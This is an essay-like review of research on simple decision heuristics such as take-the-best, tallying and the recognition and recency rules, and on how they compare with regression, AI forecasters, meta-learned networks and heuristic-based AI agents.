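Ignoring information can work partly because deciding by one cue sometimes gives the same answers as weighing all of them. Suppose four yes/no cues have the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 in a linear model, which adds up the weights of the cues each option has. If only option A has the first cue, A gains 8 points. Option B can gain at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 from the other three, so A wins whichever of them B has. If both options have the first cue, or neither does, the second cue decides in the same way, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Weights are called noncompensatory when each one exceeds the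 sum of all later ones. With such weights, a person who checks the cues in this order and stops at the first difference will always agree with the linear model.

The proof only works for yes/no cues. If cues can take any value between 0 and 1, A may lead by 0.1 on the first cue, which is worth 0.8 points, while B leads by 1 on the second, which is worth 4. The linear model then chooses B, but take-the-best chooses A because it stops at the first difference. Even for yes/no cues, the proof shows only that take-the-best can match, not exceed, the linear model's accuracy with less information, provided it checks the cues in the same order.

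Şimşek measured how common such structures are in 51 data sets from fields as varied as ecology, sport and medicine, with between 12 and 601 objects each. She fitted many linear models to each data set, using a form of regression that guards against overfitting. On the yes/no versions of the data, only 17 per cent of the models on average had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the data sets almost none did. Even so, choosing between two objects by the first cue on which they differed usually gave the same answer as the whole linear model. The median agreement across data sets was 96 per cent for yes/no cues and 85 per cent for the original numbers.

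Agreement is so high because cues often favour the same option. In the median yes/no data set, 54 per cent of pairs had no conflict between the cues, so any sensible rule would make the same choice. Many other pairs resemble two piles of coins. The first pile has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the running totals (6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9) favour the first pile at every stage. Anyone who knows the order of the coins' values can tell that the first pile is worth more, without knowing what any coin is worth. Adding these pairs to those without conflict raises the median to 89 per cent.

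The single-cue rule's median accuracy equalled the linear model's on yes/no data and was 96 per cent of it on numerical data. But the rule failed on some data sets, and on the worst numerical one it was only 51 per cent as accurate as the linear model, which can hardly be better than guessing.

Şimşek's single-cue rule also took its order of cues, and the direction of each, from the fitted linear model. She points out that her results show that heuristics can succeed in natural environments, and not that they necessarily do. A person who has to find a good order for herself may do worse. (She may also do better, if the linear model's order was a poor one.)

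Other heuristics, such as the Berlin group's QuickEst, exploit other structures. QuickEst estimates quantities such as a city's population by going through a list of features and stopping at the first one the city lacks. If a German city has no team in the top football league, the estimate is the rounded average population of the cities without one. This works because small cities are far more common than large ones, so stopping early is usually right. The same rule would do badly in a country where most cities were large.

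### Rival learning methods

Outperforming regression proves less about the heuristics than it seems to, although regression was a natural comparison. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) point out that regression is not a standard of rational inference in the way that probability theory is. Regression assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which is true only in a limited range of cases. A method without this assumption might use all the information and still predict well.

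Chater and colleagues therefore held a new competition on the German cities, with rivals from psychology and machine learning. Nearest neighbour finds the most similar pair in its training data and gives that pair's correct answer. The generalized context model uses all the training pairs and gives similar ones more weight. The other rivals were a neural network and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. They trained each method on part of the 6,806 possible comparisons (every pair of cities, in both orders), then tested it on all of them.

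Take-the-best again did well, but not noticeably better than the rivals. The test was flawed because it included the comparisons that the methods had learned from, which helps methods that store past cases, especially when they have seen many. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats the heuristic's better performance than regression as a sign that ignoring information has a special advantage. Parpart and colleagues cite the same study as support for the claim that complex methods come to outperform simple ones as the sample grows.

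Chater and colleagues also dispute what a heuristic's success shows about rationality, arguing that classical theories of rational choice and inference explain why a simple rule succeeds, whether or not its users follow those theories. They compare this to a bird's wing, which comes close to the best aerodynamic design. Engineers use the mathematics of flight to explain why the wing works, although no bird does the calculation. The proof about noncompensatory weights, for example, explains why take-the-best works in certain environments by showing that a weighted sum would give the same answers.

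### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues give the strongest reply, because they accept that heuristics often beat regression but explain it differently. In Bayesian inference, a prior states how plausible each possible answer is before the data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to move the conclusion away from it. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so it fits chance variation in the sample as if it were a real pattern. Parpart and colleagues show that tallying and take-the-best lie at the opposite extreme, where the prior is so strong that some of the data have no influence.

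Their derivation of tallying starts from ridge regression, a standard way to reduce overfitting. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors on the known cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. This is equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation η. Since θ = σ²/η², a smaller η means a stronger prior and a larger θ. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is already known, so no weight can have the wrong sign.

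As η approaches zero, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratio of any two weights approaches one. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter in a choice between two options, because dividing every weight by a million would not change which option has the higher total. In the limit, therefore, the model counts every cue equally, as tallying does.

For take-the-best, the researchers use another prior, which suppresses information about the overlap between cues but preserves each cue's own relationship with the criterion. When this prior is infinitely strong, a cue's weight depends only on its validity *v*, in proportion to 2*v* − 1, so a cue that is right half the time gets no weight and one that is always right gets the most. Choosing the option favoured by the highest-weighted cue that distinguishes the two options then gives take-the-best. The researchers add this last step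 as a separate decision rule, so the prior explains why take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues but not why it stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options.

Parpart and colleagues tested models between ordinary regression and the heuristics on the 20 data sets of the 1999 comparison, splitting each one at random 1,000 times. With only 10 or 20 pairs to learn from, take-the-best beat regression in 18 data sets and tallying beat it in 11, which confirms the Berlin group's original finding. But they report that models with priors of medium strength did better than both regression and the heuristics in all 20 data sets. These models use all the information but give less weight to the parts that a small sample can't establish reliably.

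After nine days, the café owner's own average and the fixed guess of 100 both have an expected squared error of 1,000. If she predicts the midpoint between them, she halves the bias, which cuts the squared bias from 100 to 25, and halves the influence of her own records, which cuts the variance from 100 to 25. Her expected squared error, including 900 from noise, is then 25 + 25 + 900 = 950, lower than with either method alone. In general, if the fixed guess has squared bias *B* and her own average has variance *V*, the best mixture of the two has an expected squared error of *BV*/(*B* + *V*), excluding noise, which is always smaller than both *B* and *V*.

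To find the best mixture, though, she would have to know how far the guess of 100 is from the truth, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need to guess. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 strengths of prior and compared their scores on the test pairs, so they chose their best model partly with hindsight. Take-the-best needs no such adjustment. But the best strength was roughly the same whether the models learned from 10 pairs or 115, which suggests someone could find it from early data and keep using it.

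When they gave all the models the correct direction of every cue in advance, tallying no longer beat regression. Apparently regression had done badly on small samples in the original comparison largely because it sometimes got a direction wrong, for example by treating a fireplace as something that lowers a house's price. An expert who knows the directions of the cues could supply them to a simple rule or to a complex model, and a small sample would then do less harm to the complex model's predictions.

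Simple heuristics are often accurate, and with few data they often beat an unregularized regression, which supports a modest form of the first premise. They do well when their built-in assumptions are roughly right, but a method that applies similar assumptions less rigidly can usually do better. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that heuristics are accurate *because* they ignore information.

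### Google Flu Trends and the recency rule

In all these tests, the new cases came from the same data set as the old ones. Parpart and colleagues, who claim that more information always helps, also assume that the model correctly describes how its environment produces data. In a changing world, a relationship that held last year may have disappeared, and a large store of old data can then make predictions worse.

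The Berlin group's favourite example has become Google Flu Trends, which used people's Google searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared these estimates with a recency heuristic that uses one number. It predicts that this week's share will equal the share in the most recent week. In a Behavioral Scientist chart covering March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic's predictions are almost impossible to tell apart from the real figures. Google's system underestimated the spread of flu in the summer of 2009, when swine flu broke out unexpectedly. Google then updated the system, and did so twice more before closing it in 2015, but the heuristic was still more accurate over the period.

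In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Gigerenzer traces the rule to psychology, where Thomas Brown formulated a "Law of Recency" in 1838. It holds that recent experiences come to mind faster than distant ones and often guide decisions on their own. Gigerenzer says more recent research finds that people rely on the latest events when a situation is unstable and the distant past is a poor guide, rather than doing so automatically.

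Recency succeeds for a different reason from take-the-best. It predicts flu accurately because it ignores data that have gone out of date. Its variance is high because it depends on a single observation. If the café owner predicted that today's number of customers would equal yesterday's, her expected squared error would be 900 + 900 = 1,800, nearly twice that of any other method she has tried. Averaging many days is far better for her because the true average stays at 110. But the level of flu rises and falls over the season, so an average over many months would be badly biased, while last week's figure is usually close to this week's.

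The recency rule is always a week behind and can never predict the start of an epidemic. It also needs someone to count the doctor visits promptly, and searches would be more useful where nobody does. The rule beat Google's system, but that does not show that the searches held no useful information, and a model could use both the searches and last week's count.

Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity makes the recency rule for flu accurate. She argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. This seems right, because "always predict the average of the past ten years" is just as simple as the recency rule but would miss every epidemic. A complicated model can also be adaptable if it gives older data less weight or relearns its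 relationships as new figures arrive.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) answered their critics with a second heuristic, trend-recency, which assumes that the latest change will continue. If the share of flu visits rose by half a percentage point last week, it predicts another rise of half a point this week. This helps while an epidemic is growing, but at the peak it predicts a further rise just as the numbers start to fall. Someone therefore has to decide when to use each rule.

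### The stable-world principle and AI forecasters in 2026

According to what Gigerenzer calls the stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best on well-defined, stable problems with plenty of data. He gives chess and Go as examples, since their rules never change. For ill-defined situations that can change unexpectedly, he thinks designers should look to the heuristics people use.

On this view, complex algorithms seem likely to struggle with predicting world events. In February 2026 the evidence still seemed to support this. Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy, launched a continuous comparison of people and AI systems and announced that people were ahead. It projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

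The gap seems to have closed sooner. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, the questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost.

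One tournament is weak evidence because luck affects who wins. A better test is ForecastBench, a changing set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July, the institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, according to Hindustan Times. An earlier study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

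Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the AI systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the skilled people. Its writer works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but he is cautious about the tournaments and compares them to exhibition matches. The profits that some companies report deserve even more caution. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case selected from a very large number of accounts.

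These systems succeed without ignoring information. Most use large language models inside a program that guides them through lengthy research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. When asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, it read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7 per cent after five minutes. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Telling the Future argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. AI systems can instead base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before, which is information the recency rule ignores.

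Complex systems now do about as well as the best people on tournament questions about subjects such as oil prices and hantavirus outbreaks, and the stable-world principle gave no reason to expect that. A defender of the principle could reply that the tournament questions are well defined, since each has a deadline and a precise test for what counts as a "yes", and that many ask about the next few months, when most things change little. But next week's share of flu visits is defined just as precisely and is even nearer in time. If the flu counts as an unstable problem because swine flu can appear without warning, then oil prices and hantavirus outbreaks count as well.

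Castle's distinction helps explain how the new forecasters differ from Google Flu Trends. Google's system relied on relationships between searches and illness found in past data, and these could become outdated between updates. The new forecasters are far more complex, but they read the latest news before each forecast. They also keep the long historical record that a pure recency rule would discard. If the recency rule's advantage was its adaptability, complex systems can now have that advantage too.

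These results don't show whether a simple rule could do as well on the same questions. The tournaments compared AI systems with people, and many of the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. A fairer test of Gigerenzer's claim would be to enter a rule such as "nothing will change" or "the latest figure will hold" in the Metaculus Cup and see where it finished. Such a rule would probably do well on questions about prices over a few weeks, but it would be less useful on the hantavirus question, where there may be no earlier figure to repeat.

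The AI systems' success may also not extend to the questions that matter most for decisions. A government considering a vaccine mandate needs to know what would happen with it and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one of the two futures happens.

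## Whether people use these heuristics, and how they choose among them

A rule can be accurate without anyone using it, so the second premise needs evidence about people. Psychologists have mostly tested the recognition heuristic and take-the-best, because both make definite predictions about what a person will ignore.

### Tests of the recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 University of Chicago students every pair of the 25 or 30 largest German cities and asked which city had more inhabitants. The students also marked which names they recognised. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average.

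This figure is the share of choices that matched the heuristic, not the share of students who used it. Someone who has heard of Berlin probably also knows that it is the capital and has an airport. She will choose Berlin over a city she has never heard of whether she counts these facts, weighs them or ignores them.

In another experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught 21 students a fact that could count against choosing a city they knew. The students learned that nine of the 30 largest cities had a team in the top football league, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78 per cent of pairs. They also learned that four familiar cities had a team and four others did not. Goldstein and Gigerenzer then paired the familiar cities without a team with unfamiliar ones. The students chose the familiar city as the larger in 273 of 296 cases (92 per cent), and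 12 students did so every time.

This seems to show that nothing can outweigh recognition, but the football information was too weak to test that. Five of the other 22 cities had a team, so an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having one. If it had none, football gave no guidance. From football alone, the probability that the unfamiliar city was larger was

(5/22 × 0.78) + (17/22 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56,

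or odds of about 1.3 to 1. A recognition validity of 0.8, which is what Chicago students had for German cities, gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the familiar city. If the two cues err independently, someone who weighed both would still choose the familiar city, at odds of about 3 to 1. The experiment rules out students who gave recognition no weight, but not students who weighed it against football.

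*Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)* (Oppenheimer, 2003) reports stronger contrary evidence. Oppenheimer asked 50 people at Stanford to compare the sizes of nearby towns, such as Sausalito and Milpitas, with those of cities he had invented, such as Heingjing and Rio Del Sol. They chose the town they recognised as the larger in only 37 per cent of the usable trials. He then asked 172 students to compare invented cities with places famous for reasons unrelated to their size, such as Chernobyl, Timbuktu and Nantucket. They chose the real place slightly over 40 per cent of the time.

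A trial was usable only if the person recognised the real place and marked the invented one as unfamiliar, which left 81 of a possible 300 trials in the first experiment and 410 of 1,032 in the second. Goldstein and Gigerenzer restrict their heuristic to uncertain inferences, so it may not cover someone who already knows that Sausalito is small. The second experiment was meant to avoid this problem, but anyone who knows about the Chernobyl disaster could work out that few people live there now.

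Oppenheimer points out that his participants had the same task as the Chicago students, with different cities. This is his reply to the possible objection that they simply chose a different strategy from the toolbox. If people have to think about what they know of a city before deciding whether to rely on recognition, they are using more than recognition, and the rule is less fast and frugal than it seemed.

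Recognition by itself influences people's judgements. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities in weekly sessions. In the fourth week, the participants compared cities they had first come across in the experiment with cities whose names were new to them. They chose the familiar name 74 per cent of the time, although they had learned nothing else about either city.

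It is less clear that recognition stops people from considering anything else. Bröder and Newell's (2008) review of their own and related experiments, *Challenging some common beliefs*, describes a study designed to suit the recognition heuristic. Other knowledge still affected the decisions of half the participants.

### Take-the-best and the price of information

In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic* (Bröder, 2000), participants played stockbrokers predicting which of two companies' shares would be more profitable. Before each prediction, they could buy up to four yes/no facts, or cues, about the companies. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), report that Bröder classed 65 per cent of participants as users of take-the-best when information was expensive, and about 15 per cent when it was cheap or free. Bröder's design made the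 heuristic easier to follow because he told participants how valid each cue was and sold the cues only in order of validity.

Newell and Shanks let people buy cues in any order. The four cues had validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and each cost 1p. A correct prediction earned 5p, or 10p for half the participants in the first experiment. After 60 practice trials with free information, each person made 120 predictions. In the table, people count as users of take-the-best if they bought cues in order of validity and, after finding one that differed between the companies, bought another on fewer than 20 per cent of trials. This threshold allows for slips.

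| Experiment | Did participants know the order of the cues? | Did chance affect which share won? | Users of take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, they had to learn it | yes | 1 of 16 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 4 of 12 |
| 3 | yes | no | 11 of 24 |

The one user in the first experiment swapped the two weakest cues, whose validities were almost equal. Newell and Shanks give a higher figure, 75 per cent, for the third experiment. This seems to be a percentage of the 16 people who searched in the right order, and seems to include someone who guessed without buying anything on 86 per cent of trials.

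The first experiment confirmed that price affects how much information people buy. On 64 per cent of trials, people who could earn 10p kept buying information after they had found a deciding cue, compared with 15 per cent for those who could earn only 5p. But two people in the 5p group mostly guessed without buying any information, which is frugal but does not follow take-the-best.

In the third experiment, take-the-best was also the most profitable strategy. Following it strictly would earn £3.50, compared with about £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying every cue. Two participants were equally accurate, but the one who bought every cue made £0.75, while the one who never bought more than she needed made £3.47. In the second experiment, some people said they kept buying cues because even a company with every cue in its favour occasionally lost, so they didn't trust one cue on its own.

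Eight of the 120 pairs in the third experiment were especially informative because take-the-best gives the wrong answer on them. In one of these pairs, the most valid cue favours one company and the other three favour its rival. Eleven of the 24 participants got all eight wrong when they had to buy the cues one by one on a computer. When they saw the same pairs on paper, with every cue visible and free, only two got all eight wrong.

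Researchers can't tell from most other pairs which rule someone is using. Şimşek found that a single-cue rule and a weighted sum agreed on 96 per cent of pairs in a typical yes/no data set, so a person who always weighed every cue could appear to follow take-the-best almost perfectly. Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007), in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, add that a process that compares all the cues at once could produce the same choices as take-the-best if it weighted them suitably. Researchers therefore also record which cues people look up, in what order, and how long they take to decide.

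These records have limits too, because someone may look up a cue and then ignore it. Newell and Shanks reply that nobody would pay for information they did not intend to use. But in a later experiment that Bröder and Newell describe, 38 per cent of participants kept paying for a useless cue.

People may also search in a different order from the one take-the-best prescribes. Bröder and Newell report that, with enough practice, people in a simulated stock market tended to search by a cue's success, which depends on both its validity *v* and its discrimination rate *d*. Success is the share of all pairs that someone would get right if she used only that cue and guessed whenever it didn't help:

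*s* = *v* × *d* + ½ × (1 − *d*).

Among the nine cues for German cities, the national-capital cue has perfect validity but distinguishes only 2 per cent of pairs, so its success is 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51. The football cue has a success of 0.61. Take-the-best uses the capital cue first, but a person who searched by success would use it eighth.

### Choosing a rule for the task

People adjust their strategy to the payoffs to some extent. In a series of experiments, Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of cues the same and varied the payoffs, so that extra information was worth buying in only some conditions. Across 11 conditions, the share of people classed as using take-the-best was higher when the heuristic was more profitable relative to a weighted sum (a correlation of 0.83). But in every condition, a substantial minority used the less profitable strategy.

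People were much worse at changing a strategy once they had settled on it. When the researchers changed the payoffs partway through, most participants kept using the same strategy, and a hint that something had changed helped only slightly. The researchers also tested 15 personality dimensions to find out why people differ, but none correlated with a preference for one strategy.

The toolbox theory has to explain how people choose among heuristics. Sometimes the problem settles the choice by ruling heuristics out. For example, nobody can use the recognition heuristic when both names are familiar. But often several heuristics would work. If people need another rule to choose among them, they may need yet another to choose that rule, the same regress that made Darwin's constrained optimisation so slow.

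Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) proposed that people learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has paid off. In their model, each rule *i* has a strength *q*(*i*), and a person with *k* rules chooses rule *i* with probability

*p*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) / [*q*(1) + *q*(2) + … + *q*(*k*)].

She then adds what she earned to the strength of the rule she used. She doesn't have to calculate which rule is best, so she avoids the regress.

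The model also predicts that old habits persist. Suppose a weighted sum has built up a strength of 90 and take-the-best a strength of 10, so she uses take-the-best 10 per cent of the time. The environment then changes so that take-the-best earns 2 points per use and the weighted sum earns 1. If she uses take-the-best next, its probability rises to 12/102, or 11.8 per cent. If she uses the weighted sum, which is nine times as likely, the probability of take-the-best falls to 10/101, or 9.9 per cent. On average, one trial raises that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so she will take a long time to switch.

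Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths explain strategy choice by resource rationality, the view that a mind makes the best use it can of limited computation. On this view, the best rule *h* for a problem is the one with the highest value of

expected reward from *h* − cost of the time and effort that *h* takes.

Suppose a weighted sum is right 75 per cent of the time and takes effort worth 2p, while take-the-best is right 71 per cent of the time and takes effort worth 0.5p. If a correct answer earns 10p, take-the-best is better, with an average net value of 6.6p against 5.5p. If a correct answer earns £1, the weighted sum is better, with 73p against 70.5p, so a person should think harder when more is at stake.

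Working out which rule is best before every decision would bring back the regress. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people instead learn to predict roughly how well each rule will do and how long it will take, using features of the problem such as its time limit. This would let them choose sensibly on a new kind of problem, which they could not do if they had learned only a single overall strength for each rule.

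The drawbacks of each strategy are hard to measure, though, and a theorist who can weight them freely can make almost any behaviour look rational. For example, the participant who bought every cue spent more money and gained no accuracy, but she was rational if she disliked uncertainty enough. Bröder and Newell also question whether weighing several cues takes much more effort than using one. They conclude that pressures such as limited time mainly affect which strategy people choose, rather than how hard they find it to carry out.

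Bröder and Newell also discuss a theory in which people collect evidence until the odds in favour of one option reach a threshold, which varies from person to person, instead of selecting among separate rules. With the cues in Newell and Shanks's experiments, even the weakest cue gives odds of more than 2 to 1. Someone with a threshold of 2 to 1 who checks the best cues first will always stop at the first cue that tells the companies apart, and so will appear to use take-the-best. Someone with a threshold of 10 to 1 won't stop at the best cue, which gives only 4 to 1, but will stop if the next cue agrees, because together they give 12 to 1. Bröder and Newell think the existing data cannot clearly distinguish between this theory and a toolbox of separate rules. If the threshold theory is right, take-the-best describes how some people with a low threshold behave, rather than a separate rule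 that anyone uses.

### Why good toolboxes are hard to find

A person must already have good rules to choose well among them. The Berlin group says that evolution and learning have adapted people's toolbox of heuristics to its environment. For take-the-best, this means finding a good order for the cues. Twenty cues can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a computer that tried a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all.

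A better method is for a computer to work through sets of cues instead of orders. This works because the pairs left undecided for the next cue depend only on which cues came earlier, not on their order. Twenty cues form only about a million sets, but each extra cue doubles the number, so 100 cues form about 10³⁰ sets.

Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the best order of cues is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case of the problem in polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, a master's thesis in artificial intelligence, notes that the result also applies to finding an order close to the best.

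The proof is about the hardest cases, so the problem can be easy in more restricted ones. If there are only a few cues, a computer can consider every set of them. The problem is also easy if some order of the cues makes no mistakes. The computer can then repeatedly pick any cue that is never wrong about the remaining pairs and set aside the pairs it decides. Ranking the cues by validity, as take-the-best does, only requires counting how often each cue is right and wrong, but it doesn't guarantee a near-best order.

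Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) respond to the objection that simple heuristics are not really simple because ordering the cues is complex. They discuss ways to order cues without individual learning, and propose that when people do learn an order themselves, their limited knowledge keeps the computation small.

Adapting a whole toolbox is more complicated, because the number of heuristics, their contents and the way of selecting among them can all vary. Sweers shows that running a finished toolbox takes little time, but that adapting one to its environment is intractable in general. Maria Otworowska and colleagues (2018) and Patricia Rich and colleagues (2021) also reached the latter conclusion. Sweers also finds that adaptation is possible in polynomial time under certain restrictions on the environment. For example, someone could try every toolbox if the environment had only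 a few relevant facts and possible actions.

People may still have good heuristics, since their environment may be one of the easy cases. But anyone who says that evolution or learning produced a good toolbox has to explain what made the search feasible. Sweers cites simulations by Otworowska and colleagues in which evolution alone seemed unable to produce a good toolbox, even in a simple world with one correct action for each situation.

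### Models that learn their own strategies

Some researchers now use meta-learning instead of writing heuristics by hand. Meta-learning trains a neural network on thousands of small tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2022) applied it to choices between two options and limited how complex the network's strategy could be. The network behaved like different heuristics depending on the information it was given in advance. When given the cues' order of importance, it relied mainly on one cue. When given only the direction in which each cue pointed, it weighted the cues about equally, and when given neither, it used a weighted combination. People in the experiments did the same. This could explain both where heuristics come from and when people use each one, without a separate mechanism for selecting them.

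Binz's group had to specify the training tasks mathematically. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, instead had the language model Claude-v2 generate them, hoping to get tasks more like those people meet in daily life. The model first proposed what to predict and from which information, such as a person's weight from their calorie intake, and then generated the numbers. The researchers produced about 10,000 tasks each for learning numerical relationships and for learning categories, and about 7,000 for each of three kinds of choice. They trained new networks on these tasks, without any human answers, and compared the networks with people in 15 experiments.

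The networks reproduced many human patterns. Like people, they learned rising straight lines more easily than falling ones, and six well-known category problems had the same order of difficulty for them as for people. In two experiments on choosing between options, Jagadish and colleagues estimated that their model best explained the choices of 73 and 63 per cent of participants. The alternatives included a single-cue rule and equal weighting. The model's lead was much smaller in one of the category experiments, at 43 per cent against 41 per cent for an older model.

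The choice results are weaker evidence against take-the-best than they seem. Participants received no advance information about the cues, and Binz's group had already found that people combine several cues in that situation. The network that most resembled one-cue decision-making also gave the other cues some weight. Jagadish and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal, to measure how unequally this network weighted the cues. The network scored 0.34, whereas a rule that used only one of four cues would score 0.75 on the usual formula. The researchers also trained a separate network for each kind of choice, so to that extent they did the selecting themselves.

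### What a designer would have to copy

The second premise is true of some people in some conditions. Take-the-best describes many people when information is expensive and they know which cues are best, but far fewer when information is free or they have to learn the cue order themselves. A designer who wants to build "the human heuristic" into a machine therefore has to decide whose heuristic to copy, and from which situation. Copying one rule would also leave out how people change rules, including their habit of keeping an old one after it stops working well. A meta-learned network may predict people's choices better, but it doesn't provide a short rule that someone could write down.

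Easy access to information poses a particular difficulty. A program that can easily read all its cues from a database is in much the same position as Newell and Shanks's participants when they saw every cue on paper, and only 2 of those 24 people consistently chose as take-the-best predicts.

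## Heuristics in machines, designed in or learned from human text

Take-the-best fits into a few lines of code, so a machine can certainly run it. The third premise also claims that the results will be comparable, and it covers two different cases. In the first case, an engineer deliberately builds a heuristic into a machine, so the rule is known and the question is how well it works. In the second, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) may answer questions as if it used a heuristic, although nobody gave it one. Researchers then have to infer from the answers what produced them.

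### Fast-and-frugal trees that predict team-mates

In the computer game Fort Attack, three guards defend a fort against three attackers. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, replaced one guard with a program that had never played with its team-mates and could not communicate with them. To choose its own moves well, the program had to predict what the other five players would do next, and it used fast-and-frugal trees to make these predictions.

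At each step a player has eight possible actions: do nothing, move in one of four directions, turn either way, or shoot. For each type of player, Dodampegama and Sridharan trained one tree per action to predict whether the player would take it. More than one tree can output "yes", so a further tree combines the outputs into a single prediction. The trees could use 39 cues, such as each player's position and distance from the fort, and they learned from 10,000 examples. The newcomer then simulated the predicted actions, and a logical planner containing the rules of the game worked out the newcomer's best move.

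On new examples, the trees correctly predicted 85 to 87 per cent of actions for three of the four types of player, and 60 per cent for the fourth. Random guesses among eight actions would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Always predicting a player's most common action could do far better than that, but Dodampegama and Sridharan do not report its accuracy.

The predictions were at least good enough to help the team. The guards won more games with the newcomer than without it, even when the other players followed strategies it had not encountered in training. Against the most difficult strategy, they won 16 per cent of games with it and 7 per cent without it. The newcomer also shot more accurately than a guard controlled by a neural network against three of four strategies, even though the network had trained for 9.6 million steps. Against the fourth, the two were about equally accurate.

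It is unclear how much of this success is due to the trees. The newcomer started with the rules of the game in its planner, whereas the network learned from experience. A better test would keep the planner and replace the trees with other ways of predicting. Dodampegama and Sridharan tried one alternative, a form of regression called STEW, which Lichtenberg and Şimşek had applied to Tetris in 2019. STEW uses the known directions of the cues and pulls their weights towards equality, so it lies between ordinary regression and tallying, like the models with medium-strength priors that did best in Parpart and colleagues' tests. Dodampegama and Sridharan chose the trees after testing both on unseen examples, but do not report the size of the difference.

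The trees also resemble human heuristics only in form. A computer fitted them to records of games between programs, and nobody asked whether a human guard would use the same cues.

### An assistant that interprets ambiguous requests

A household assistant often has to guess what people mean. In a simulated home built by Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, a user asks the agent to put a book on the table, then calls out "Could you switch on …", and the agent doesn't hear the rest. A logical filter first rules out everything that can't be switched on, which leaves a lamp, a television and a microwave. The agent then scores each object on how well it fits the situation (here, reading), how well it matches the user's habits, and how recently anyone used it. Finally, it weights the scores and adds them up:

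| Object | Fit with the situation (weight 0.40) | User's habits (weight 0.45) | Recent use (weight 0.15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Television | 0.300 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Microwave | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.19 |

If the highest total is less than 25 per cent above the second highest, the agent can ask the user what they meant. The lamp's total is 75 per cent higher than the television's, so the agent switches on the lamp without asking.

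Fu and Sridharan say that their scores draw on the recognition heuristic and on "weighted tallying". However, tallying uses no weights, and the agent computes a weighted sum, the usual alternative to the Berlin group's heuristics.

Take-the-best and a weighted sum can give different answers. In another of their examples, the agent has just filled a cup from a kettle when the user asks for "the hot beverage". The user's habits don't distinguish between the cup, the kettle and a thermos. The kettle fits the situation slightly better, scoring 0.37 to the cup's 0.35. If the agent used take-the-best and checked the scores in order of weight, it would stop there and bring the kettle. The weighted sum also includes recent use, which strongly favours the cup, so the agent correctly brings the cup.

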